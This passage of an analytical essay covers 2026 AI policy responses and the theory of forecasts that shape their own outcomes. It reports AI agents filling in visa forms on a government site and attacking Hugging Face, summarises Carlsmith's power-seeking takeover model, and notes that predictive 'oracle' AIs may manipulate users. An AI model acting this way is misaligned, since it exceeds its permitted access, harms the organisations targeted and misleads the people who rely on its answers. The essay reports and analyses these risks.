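Ten days later the administration took a firmer line on incident reporting. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model it was testing had filled in 20 visa applications on the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. Officials had processed none of them, and the model had not broken into any of the department's systems. A day after this disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, declared that every AI company must report and fix such incidents (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but named no penalties for companies that ignore it (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

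The warnings of extinction in September led to a voluntary accord, while 20 useless visa forms led to a mandate within about a day. The forms may only have been the last in a series of incidents that led to the mandate, because OpenAI's agents had already attacked Hugging Face and got into government websites. Either way, the administration was reacting to things AI systems had done, which it found easier to act on than predictions.

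When the task force met the companies that signed the accord on 3 December, they agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The schedule is modest, but it gives the accord its first deadlines that outsiders can check.

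### China

Both Trump and Amodei argue against stopping because China could take the lead, so how long any American restraint lasts depends partly on the Chinese government. In late September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

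When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", in the Chinese state news agency's wording, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). The warnings of 2026 probably contributed only a little to that commitment, because Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

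Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that AI was almost entirely good but had some bad sides, and that people had to be very careful with them. That concern could also support a call for a treaty, but he concluded that the United States would not allow any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports.

The talks also took place during a dispute over computer chips. The United States had tightened its restrictions on sales to China a few days earlier, and China's Commerce Ministry had threatened to retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports a Chinese promise of closer cooperation on AI, but no breakthrough. Bessent said after the meeting that the restrictions on advanced chips would continue. American officials may see no conflict between cooperating on accidents and slowing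 a rival down. But Chinese officials could easily see Amodei's plan as another export control, because it calls for democracies to agree among themselves before approaching authoritarian governments.

When Trump and Xi met in November, their officials still had to work out the details of the incident channel. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate attack. But it would not show either government how close the other was to superintelligence or whether the other was holding back, which is what a government most needs to know before it slows down.

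### Congress and the states

Congress had not passed a law on frontier AI safety by the beginning of December 2026, but its members had begun to write much stricter bills. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would still have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). On 19 November one of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, announced a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force.

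Hashim and colleagues compare the FRONTIER Act with two new bills, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Under all three, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would arrange for advanced models to be tested, and the government could block dangerous ones. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release and leave the testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to other people.

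The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, the renamed safety institute, set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It is the first bill to allow this, and the provision closely resembles the limits on the rate of progress that Amodei had proposed in September. The resemblance is better evidence of influence than the dates alone, but the drafters could also have taken the idea from the employees' July letter or from years of similar proposals by researchers.

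Most of the bill would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, developers would have until July 2028 to comply, and Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher before then. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. He told the Senate that many of the "most knowledgeable people in the world" say nobody can control the technology, according to AP. Few politicians in 2026 cited expert warnings so plainly as their reason for a bill.

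Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, so a bill that Trump vetoes would also need many Republican votes, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican supporter so far.

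State governments have been as divided as the federal government. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in September 2024 and signed a narrower one a year later. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it. In Utah, Fiefia, whose bill the White House opposed, beat a sitting Republican senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote. The White House's opposition didn't end his career, though voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to the bill.

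### What experiments say about readers and officials

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), describes three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with.

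This is good evidence against the complaint as it applies to the public. But a respondent can worry about two things at once, while a legislature has limited time and has to choose between subjects. Extinction could still crowd out other subjects there, or be crowded out itself. The White House's March framework dealt entirely with children, electricity bills and other present concerns.

Research on officials is scarcer, and the best of it is not about AI. In *Behavioral consequences of probabilistic precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals hypothetical decisions with the chances given in either numbers or words. Those who saw numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather more information. If officials treat AI the same way, a published percentage might be more likely to lead to an inquiry than a ban.

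In the experiments reported in Vivalt and Coville's *How do policymakers update their beliefs?* (2023), policymakers who saw the results of development programmes changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how uncertain a result was. If officials respond to AI risk estimates in the same way, as seems likely, they would underreact to warnings. They would also treat the surveyed researchers' median of 10% as much firmer than it is, because a median doesn't show how widely the answers vary.

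Persuading an official also doesn't guarantee a change in policy. In experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021, *How Research Affects Policy*) measured the effect of research on policy itself. They told randomly chosen mayors about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes, and those mayors' municipalities became 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. That is a large effect for a short briefing. But reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and face little opposition, whereas slowing AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a great deal, for a benefit that nobody can demonstrate in advance.

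Nobody seems to have published a trial of whether giving officials a probability of AI catastrophe changes what they do. Researchers could run one on Congress by sending some offices a briefing with the 10% figure and others the same briefing without it, then comparing how many members in each group sponsor the SAFE AI Act.

Opinion polls are even less closely tied to policy. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", but an accord Trump signed later that month set no limit on the pace of development. The poll question didn't cover what people would give up for a slower pace, such as cheaper services or part of the lead over China. An exit poll in November found that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the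 question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres. This suggests that many were thinking about land, water and electricity bills, and perhaps not about extinction at all.

### Which responses can be traced to a warning

In the second half of 2026, nearly everything that might lead a government to act on AI happened at about the same time: AI agents attacked companies, researchers resigned in protest, the companies lobbied, the Nvidia scandal broke, and voters replaced the majority in Congress. A senator's support for a strict bill in December is hard to attribute to any one of these, because the senator has several reasons and each might have been enough. The accord is also hard to explain, because the executives who signed it had been asking for some rules, resisting others, and apologising for their own agents.

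The response to Mythos is much easier to trace. It came within hours of the announcement, three months before the attack on Hugging Face and seven months before the election. Hassett explained the government's concerns on television. The administration had opposed safety rules in February but was drafting some by May, and they addressed the same danger Anthropic had described. The link from the bank meeting to the June order is weaker than the link from the announcement to the meeting, because eight weeks of lobbying followed the meeting and evidently made the order milder. Sunak's summit is the next easiest to trace because he quoted the warning himself, but he had talked to the laboratories before it appeared.

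In April, however, officials were responding to a finding about what a model could do and to private briefings from the company that built it, not to a probability of catastrophe. Neither Hassett nor Reed mentioned such a probability when they explained what had worried the White House. The October mandate was just as clearly a response to an incident.

Canada offers a rough comparison, like Merton's between industries. It had no midterm election that year and was not led by Trump, whom the companies could lobby in the United States, but its central bank still summoned the banks to discuss Mythos in the same week. The central bank may have been following Washington's example.

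## How a risk model can include its own influence

A forecaster who quantifies a danger has to assume something about how people will respond to it. In the November essay quoted earlier, Amodei objected to treating AI as having a "fixed, random probability of disaster". He argued that the chance of someone using a model to build a biological weapon depends on which safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. The chance of losing control of a model, in his view, depends on how carefully they train it, how well they understand its internal workings, and whether they withhold it when something looks wrong.

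The objection is partly fair, because a single figure hides people's choices. In the earlier four-box example, a board that saw only the overall 8% wouldn't learn that it could cut the risk from 10% to 2%.

An event can have a probability even if people can still influence it. A doctor may put a patient's chance of a heart attack at 20%, knowing that it would fall if the patient stopped smoking. The 20% includes the doctor's guess about whether the patient will stop. Outsiders, such as a small country with no AI developers, need guesses of this sort because other people's decisions are chance nodes for them. Amodei also relies on a conditional estimate, though without a figure, when he says of the risks that "with the right choices, we can make them very small".

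### What Ord's and Carlsmith's figures assume

The philosopher Toby Ord published some of the best-known figures of this kind in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risks (human extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential). He put the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at "about 1 in 6", and the chance of one from AI alone at 10%. He repeats the 1 in 6 figure in the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*.

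Ord's figures already allow for people's efforts to reduce the risks, and he wrote that they would have been substantially higher if he had assumed business as usual. He compared humanity to someone about to play Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, who will probably remove one before pulling the trigger. Taken literally, this puts the total risk without those efforts at about one in three.

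The 10% estimate of existential risk from AI is closer to an average that includes the possibility of a disappointing effort to make AI safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) instead treats it as conditional on a large effort. Suppose there is a 75% chance of a large effort, which would leave a 6% risk, and a 25% chance of a small one, which would leave a 22% risk. The overall risk is then 10%, higher than the 6% given a large effort.

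Ord's 10% already allows for people responding to growing danger, so a reader who mistakes it for the risk under business as usual, and then subtracts the benefit of a new safety law, may count the law twice. Anyone who relaxes because the figure is only 10% is relying on work that other people have yet to do. The allowance covers these responses whatever prompts them, so it doesn't show how much difference Ord's own book would make.

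Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke the danger into six claims about the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build, at an affordable cost, AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power.
2. They will have strong incentives to build and use it.
3. Building such AI so that it never seeks power in unintended ways will be much harder than building a dangerous version that still looks attractive to use.
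4. Some systems in use will seek power and do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion.
5. This will grow until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith gave each claim a rough probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5% overall. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%. The probabilities depend partly on people's decisions, since the fourth claim requires somebody to deploy a dangerous system and the fifth requires everybody to fail to stop it. But he did not condition the probabilities on any policy, so his 5% is an average over whatever developers and governments might do.

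A government can't tell from that average how much a law would help, and Carlsmith said he was not addressing which interventions could lower the risk. But his model does show that a law would have to lower at least one of the probabilities he multiplies together. A law that cut one of them by a quarter and left the others unchanged would also cut the total by a quarter, from 5% to 3.75%. The government would still have to estimate how much the law would cut that probability.

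When a forecaster revises a figure, readers also need to know whether people changed the risk or researchers learned more about it. Ord's *The Precipice Revisited* illustrates the difference with climate change. People have kept emissions below business-as-usual levels, which lowered the risk. Researchers have also narrowed their estimate of how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would likely cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. That finding made extreme warming look less likely without anyone having acted to prevent it. An earlier forecast could have helped keep emissions down, but it could not have changed how the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

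### Estimates for named policies

The simplest way to handle the response is to leave it out and say so. The forecaster publishes a no-response estimate, and beside it the risk under each policy that somebody might adopt. An invented case shows the steps. A government may or may not regulate AI, and a rival developer may or may not rush. The forecaster estimates the risk of harm in each combination:

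| | No rush | Rush |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 5% | 12% |
| No regulation | 15% | 30% |

If nobody reacts to the estimate, the chance of regulation is 10% and the chance of a rush is 20%, which gives a no-response estimate of 16.8%. The risk would be 6.4% with regulation and 18% without it. An agreement that ruled out a rush but left the chance of regulation at 10% would lower the risk to 14%.

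Official forecasters have long worked this way. The US Congressional Budget Office projects spending and taxes assuming that existing laws stay as they are, and estimates separately what each bill would change. In its baseline, temporary tax cuts end on schedule even when most people expect Congress to extend them. The Bank of England has usually based its main inflation forecast on the interest rates that financial markets expect, and published another that holds rates constant. If the main forecast shows inflation missing the target, investors may take this as a hint that the Bank will choose different rates, so even a conditional forecast can change what people do.

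Sarma and colleagues at RAND recommend conditional questions for AI too. They write that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because knowing that an event has a 20% chance doesn't tell them whether a particular action would change that chance. They suggest asking instead how expected dates and capabilities would differ under various investment or diplomatic scenarios. They also want officials to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Such a trigger depends on a measurement, and publishing a forecast doesn't directly change what is measured.

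On reflexivity, Sarma and colleagues tell decision-makers to remember that forecasts of AGI feed into a system that responds to expectations. Shared dates could help people coordinate safety research and regulation. But forecasters and laboratories also share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't include a way to estimate how large the effect of a forecast is. (Language models drafted most of the RAND text, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.)

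Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *SAVE 2050*, propose a worldwide forecasting platform that doesn't exist yet. They suggest wording forecasts as "if no action is taken, then ..." and showing several scenarios side by side, because they worry that people who trust a gloomy forecast will decide that effort is pointless and so help make it come true. They don't test whether the wording would help.

Readers can still mistake a scenario for a prediction. Ord notes that many of the direst climate predictions were based on the worst of four standard greenhouse gas pathways, which the world is clearly not following. Those predictions may have been right about what would happen on that pathway, but anyone who took them as a forecast was too pessimistic.

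A forecaster can make a subtler mistake when a government is more likely to adopt a policy in a dangerous situation. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out dangerous or mild. A law would cut the risk of harm from 30% to 15% in the dangerous case and from 4% to 2% in the mild case. The government passes the law 90% of the time if tests show that AI is dangerous, but only 10% of the time if they show it is mild. The chance of harm is then 13.7% when there is a law and 6.6% when there isn't, so the law appears to double the risk, even though it halves the risk in both cases. To judge the law, the forecaster has to compare the risk if the government passed it whatever the tests showed, which is 8.5%, with the risk if the government never passed it, which is 17%.

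### Adding publication to the model

A forecaster can also add the decision to publish to the model as a decision node, with arrows to the choices it may influence. The forecaster then needs a second set of inputs, the probability of each choice if the estimate is published. Suppose that publishing frightens the government, raising the chance of regulation from 10% to 40%, and alarms the rival, raising the chance of a rush from 20% to 35%. If regulation and the rush are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more or less likely, the calculation is as follows.

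| Outcome | Chance if withheld | Chance if published | Risk of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation, no rush | 8% | 26% | 5% |
| Regulation and a rush | 2% | 14% | 12% |
| Neither | 72% | 39% | 15% |
| A rush alone | 18% | 21% | 30% |
| **Overall risk if withheld** | | | **16.8%** |
| **Overall risk if published** | | | **15.1%** |

The forecaster calculates the overall risk by multiplying the chance of each outcome by the risk of harm under that outcome, then adding the results. Publication lowers the overall risk by 1.7 percentage points. The extra regulation alone would have lowered it to 13.4%, and the extra rushing alone would have raised it to 19%.

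Whether publication raises or lowers the risk depends on guesses about the response. If the chance of regulation rose to 40%, publication would raise the risk if the chance of a rush passed about 49%. If the chance of a rush were 35%, publication would raise the risk if the chance of regulation stayed below about 27%. Assuming that the chance of regulation would rise from 10% to 40% is generous. In the Brazilian experiment described earlier, telling mayors about research made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt a cheap and uncontroversial policy. If publication also raised the chance of regulation by 10 points, to 20%, the risk would rise to 17.7%.

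Whether regulation and a rush are independent matters less in this example. If they never happened together, publication would lower the risk from 17% to 16.25%. If they happened together as often as their probabilities allow, publication would lower it from 16.2% to 13.45%. More overlap lowers the risk because a rush adds only 7 percentage points with regulation, compared with 15 without it.

A missing arrow could distort the estimate more. Publication might also attract investors to AI or lead developers to share fewer test results with outsiders. A forecaster who left out those effects could conclude that publication reduces risk when it doesn't. The table wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its arithmetic would still be correct.

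### Publishing the figure that stays correct

The publication box compares publishing with silence, but it doesn't determine which figure to publish. People would presumably react more strongly to 30% than to 15%, so the forecaster needs to know the response to every figure that might appear. Suppose that each percentage point in the published estimate adds two points to the chance of regulation and one point to the chance of a rush. An estimate of 15% then produces the 40% and 35% in the table. For estimates up to 45%, the response function is

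R(p) = 0.1684 − 0.09p − 0.16p².

If the forecaster publishes the no-response estimate of 16.8%, the true risk falls to 14.9%. If the forecaster publishes 14.9% instead, the true risk is 15.1%. Publishing the fixed point, 15.1%, leaves the true risk at 15.1%.

This method gives a single headline figure that stays correct, but it needs far more information than the publication box and is easy to get wrong. If each point in the estimate adds two points to the chance of a rush instead of one, publishing 15.1% leads to a risk of 16.9%, slightly more than if the forecaster had published nothing. Even a correct headline figure averages over the choices people might make, so a government that reads 15.1% still can't tell what regulation would achieve. The forecaster should therefore print the estimates for each policy next to the headline figure.

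### Learning the response from data

A business that makes many similar predictions can observe how people respond instead of guessing. If a bank charges more interest to a borrower it predicts will probably default, the higher interest makes default more likely, and the bank can see this in its records. In 2020 Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, together with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic, set out the theory of performative prediction for such cases.

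The theory describes a predictive model by its settings, θ, and writes D(θ) for the data that people produce once someone puts that model to use. A loss function ℓ measures the model's error on a single observation. The *performative risk* PR(θ) is the average loss of the model θ on the data D(θ), in other words its average error in the world that it helped to create. ("Risk" here means prediction error and has nothing to do with danger.)

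A model θ is *performatively stable* if no other model would better predict D(θ), the data that results from deploying θ. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk of any model, with each model's risk measured on the data that its own deployment would produce.

One of the paper's examples is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the coin lands heads 60% of the time if the forecast is 50%, and that each additional percentage point in the forecast raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a percentage point. A forecast of 62.5% is stable, because it makes the coin land heads 62.5% of the time. But the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 66.7%, which makes the coin land heads 63.3% of the time. That forecast is slightly wrong, but it makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. By the same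 measure, a forecast that makes a catastrophe nearly certain can score as well as one that makes it nearly impossible, because both outcomes are easy to predict.

A bank can search for a stable model by retraining. It fits a model, lets borrowers react, fits a new model to the resulting data, and repeats. Hardt, Mendler-Dünner and their co-authors proved that this leads to a single stable model if the loss function is smooth and curved enough and

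ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly people respond to the model, so changing the settings by one unit shifts the data by at most ε units. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the settings or the data change. People's response has to be weak compared with how clearly the data distinguish the best model from nearby ones. Each round of retraining then multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

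For a single probability and squared error, β and γ both equal 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1, the same limit that applied to republishing an estimate. Raising the published estimate by one percentage point must change the true probability by less than one percentage point. In the regulation example, the change is about a seventh of a percentage point near the fixed point, which is why two corrections were enough.

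Even when retraining settles, it can settle on a bad model. In an example in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, and retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk.

Forecasters of AI catastrophe can't learn the response by retraining, because there has not yet been an AI catastrophe to learn from. The 2020 paper's guarantee for limited data requires a number of observations in each round that grows with (1/(εδ))^m, where ε is the strength of the response, δ is the error the forecaster will tolerate, and m is the number of quantities in each observation. With one quantity, a response of a seventh and a tolerance of five percentage points, this is 140 outcomes per round, before some further factors. A bank, by comparison, can collect thousands of loan records between one model and the next.

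Even for more common outcomes, such as new laws or delayed releases, there is little data. AI Impacts has released only a handful of surveys, and the world changed a great deal between them. The response to an estimate is also likely to change over time, although the theory assumes it stays the same. A median of 10% probably affected readers differently in September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, than it would have a year earlier. With so few surveys, each in different circumstances, nobody can separate the effect of the figure from the effects of other events.

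"Performative Prediction", the paper that introduced the theory, faced a smaller version of this problem. Its simulation of credit scoring used real loan applicants' records but had to assume how the applicants would respond. An AI forecaster also has to assume a response, and can at least publish the result under several assumptions.

### Readers who know that the model includes them

Readers who learn that a model already allows for their reaction may react to that as well. Suppose the forecaster publishes 15.1% with a note saying that the figure assumes a 40% chance of regulation. A minister may conclude that regulation will probably come without her help. If enough officials think the same, regulation becomes less likely and the 15.1% is too low. The forecaster could allow for this too and explain it in another note, but officials might then react to that note.

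The regress can end if R(p) describes how people respond to the whole document, including the notes. At a fixed point, the figure already accounts for people knowing that the model anticipates them, so that knowledge doesn't make the figure wrong.

But the notes may change which figure is correct. If officials who read them leave more of the work to others, so that each point in the estimate adds only one point to the chance of regulation instead of two, the fixed point rises to 17.1%. That is slightly higher than the 16.8% risk if the forecaster publishes nothing, so in this example publishing the estimate with an honest explanation raises the risk, although publishing it without one would have lowered it.

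The problem is different when a single reader controls the outcome and can defy the prediction, like the board in the earlier example. If a president alone decides whether to regulate, it is better to treat his choice as a decision node and estimate the risk for each option. If the chance of a rush is 35%, the forecaster can tell him that the risk is about 7% if he regulates and about 20% if he doesn't. These estimates don't require predicting his choice, but they still depend on a prediction of what the rival will do.

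### When a forecaster can ignore the effect

Most of this work is unnecessary if hardly any decision-makers will see the estimate. The forecaster can roughly calculate the average effect of publication by multiplying the chance that the estimate reaches someone who would act on it by the change in risk if it does. With a 1% chance and a change of 1.7 percentage points, the average effect is 0.017 percentage points, which is smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of the risk of an AI disaster.

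A shift of 1.7 points would also make little difference to the accuracy of a widely read estimate. Researchers' answers to the AI Impacts question differ by far more than that, so most forecasters probably have much larger errors. But it matters a great deal to the decision whether to publish, because a change of that size in the chance of a catastrophe would be an enormous benefit or harm, depending on its direction. A forecaster may therefore be able to leave the response out of the headline figure and still need to estimate it before publishing.

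The number of people who read a risk estimate is a poor measure of its influence, because one reader who runs a frontier developer can matter more than a million other readers. Even an obscure estimate may reach that person through someone else's paper.

Forecasters can also overlook their combined effect. If fifty forecasters each move the risk by 0.05 points in the same direction, each can reasonably leave the change out of their model, but then no model includes the combined change of 2.5 points. Forecasters can avoid this by modeling all published warnings as one influence, much as Ord allowed for humanity's response as a whole.

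## What honest forecasting requires when the forecast has effects

A forecaster who has worked out how readers will react still needs a reason to report the result honestly. Forecasting tournaments provide one by using a *proper scoring rule*, a way of grading forecasts that gives honest reports the best score on average. The best-known is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster believes an event has a 20% chance, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.16, while exaggerating to 30% gives a worse expected score of 0.17.

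That reasoning assumes that the report has no effect on the event. In the precaution example, where R(p) = 0.30 − 0.5p, the correct figure is 20%, which gets an expected score of 0.160. But if the forecaster reports 27.5%, the extra precautions cut the true risk to 16.25%, and the expected score improves to about 0.149. In the racing example, where R(p) = 0.05 + 0.6p, a report of 0% gets the best expected score, although the true risk is then 5%.

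Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, split the expected Brier score in a way that explains these results. If p is the report and r is the true probability, the score is

(p − r)² + r(1 − r).

The term (p − r)² measures how wrong the report is. The term r(1 − r) measures how uncertain the event is, and it is largest when r is 50%. Most forecasters can improve their score only by making their reports less wrong. A forecaster with influence, like the one who made the coin more biased, can also improve it by making the event more certain to happen or more certain not to. The last two rows of the table add an invented and much more dangerous race, with R(p) = 0.35 + 0.6p.

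| Response | Report | True risk | Error | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution, honest | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| Precaution, best score | 27.5% | 16.25% | 0.013 | 0.136 | 0.149 |
| Racing, honest | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Racing, best score | 0% | 5% | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| Dangerous race, honest | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
| Dangerous race, best score | 100% | 95% | 0.003 | 0.048 | 0.050 |

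In the first two examples, the dishonest report also happens to make people safer, because when a risk is below 50%, lowering it makes the outcome more certain. In the dangerous race, the forecaster scores better by announcing that disaster is certain, and the announcement raises the risk by 7.5 points.

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, nobody will be left to grade it. The problem of grading forecasts that affect their own outcomes matters for events people survive to observe, such as accidents, new laws and the arrival of new AI capabilities.

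### Can a better score fix this?

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, proved that every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which ordinarily only the honest report gets the best score) shares the Brier score's fault. Under any such rule, readers can respond to a forecast in ways that make a wrong report score better than a correct one, even if they react mildly and only one figure is correct. If their response is smooth and otherwise more or less random, the highest-scoring report is almost never correct.

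A small change to the precaution example shows why. If the forecaster reports 21% instead of 20%, the true risk falls to 19.5%, so the report is wrong by 1.5 points. The squared error is about 0.0002, but the uncertainty falls by about 0.003, so a slight exaggeration reduces uncertainty by much more than it adds error. The exception is when the correct figure is exactly 50%, where a small shift hardly changes the uncertainty.

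Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a limit on how far the best-scoring report can be from the true risk. Under the Brier score, for a yes-or-no event, the error is at most the steepness of the response multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. The precaution example reaches this limit, since half of 22.5 points is 11.25. In the regulation example, each extra point in the published figure changed the risk by only about a seventh of a point, so the best-scoring report is about 19% and the true risk about 14.5%. Reporting 19% instead of an accurate figure improves the expected score by only 0.002, which a forecaster with a reputation to protect might well ignore.

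For yes-or-no events, a client who knows how strongly readers can respond can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired, but the rule must reward accuracy very unevenly. By the paper's formula, if each one-point change in the published forecast can move the true probability by half a point, and the client wants an error below 0.7 of a point, accuracy near 67% has to count about 360 times as much as accuracy near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule that makes the error this small is uneven in this way. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation, in a model where the client can also audit the forecaster.

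Another approach is to stop rewarding forecasters for their influence. The repeated updating described earlier does this, because each new report only has to fit readers' response to the previous one. A prediction market with many small traders can also get close to a correct figure, because no trader can move the price enough to profit from the price's effect on the world.

When more than one forecast would be correct, these methods don't determine which one the forecaster reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, where a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct if published. Honest forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.09, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to choose the one that leaves the bank likely to survive over the one that leaves it likely to fail.

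Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, has pointed out that a self-confirming prediction can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome. He was writing about "oracles", AI systems restricted to answering questions for safety. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) warned that most oracles would have a motive to manipulate their users through their answers. According to *Predicting perverse donors*, a system that only predicts can still lead people into situations that nobody would otherwise have tried, if predictions of those situations confirm themselves. A human forecaster has the same incentive but less power to search for such outcomes.

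### Scoring conditional forecasts

Conditional estimates avoid part of the problem, because publishing them doesn't make them wrong as long as the conditions cover every way readers might affect the outcome. But Boeken and colleagues show that a forecaster can still gain by lying about the option nobody takes.

In one of their examples, a client wants to take whichever of two actions is more likely to succeed. One has a 50% chance of success and the other 25%. If the forecaster reports both honestly, the client takes the better action, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster says that the better action has only a 20% chance, the client takes the worse one, and the expected score improves to about 0.19. The client never tries the better action, so its outcome can't reveal the lie.

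A forecaster of AI catastrophe has less reason to mislead a government in this way if every option carries a risk below 50%, because the safest option is then also the most predictable. But the incentive to mislead returns if the safest option is expensive. Suppose a government will pass an expensive law only if it cuts the risk by at least 20 points, and the law would actually cut it from 20% to 5%. A forecaster who says the risk without the law is 25% gets the law passed, and is then graded only on the accurate forecast of 5%.

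Boeken and colleagues discuss several remedies. A client can pay the forecaster according to how well things turn out, with a small bonus for accuracy, so that both want the same action. The client can also sometimes choose an action at random and give extra weight to results from actions it rarely takes. Or it can estimate the uncertainty from repeated outcomes and subtract it from the score, which leaves only the error. Rubi Hudson has proposed making several forecasters compete, so that one gains only what another loses. Randomising whether to regulate a frontier developer would be hard to defend, and subtracting the uncertainty requires at least two outcomes for each action. Competition looks more practical for AI, because a rival forecaster can challenge the 25% estimate before the vote.

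### Warnings that look like false alarms

Even an honest forecaster may look wrong after a successful warning. In the 1990s, programmers warned that much of the world's software stored years as two digits and would treat 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the Year 2000 bug had never been dangerous.

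The small number of serious Y2K failures doesn't by itself show whether the spending on preparation was necessary. Countries such as Italy prepared much less and also had few serious failures, so some of the spending was probably unnecessary. But those countries used software that foreign suppliers had already repaired, and many depended less on computers. A fair test would compare repaired systems with similar unrepaired ones.

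Pandemic forecasts raise the same difficulty. In March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public acted to stop it. Britain went into lockdown a week later, and far fewer people died that year. In *Three Ways in Which Pandemic Models May Perform a Pandemic* (2021), van Basshuysen, White and colleagues argue that the Imperial model may have influenced scientific advice, government policy and individual behaviour. They think such influence can make a model's predictions fail, but that a model can also succeed by changing the course of an epidemic. That kind of success is little evidence of honesty, because a wildly exaggerated model could achieve it too.

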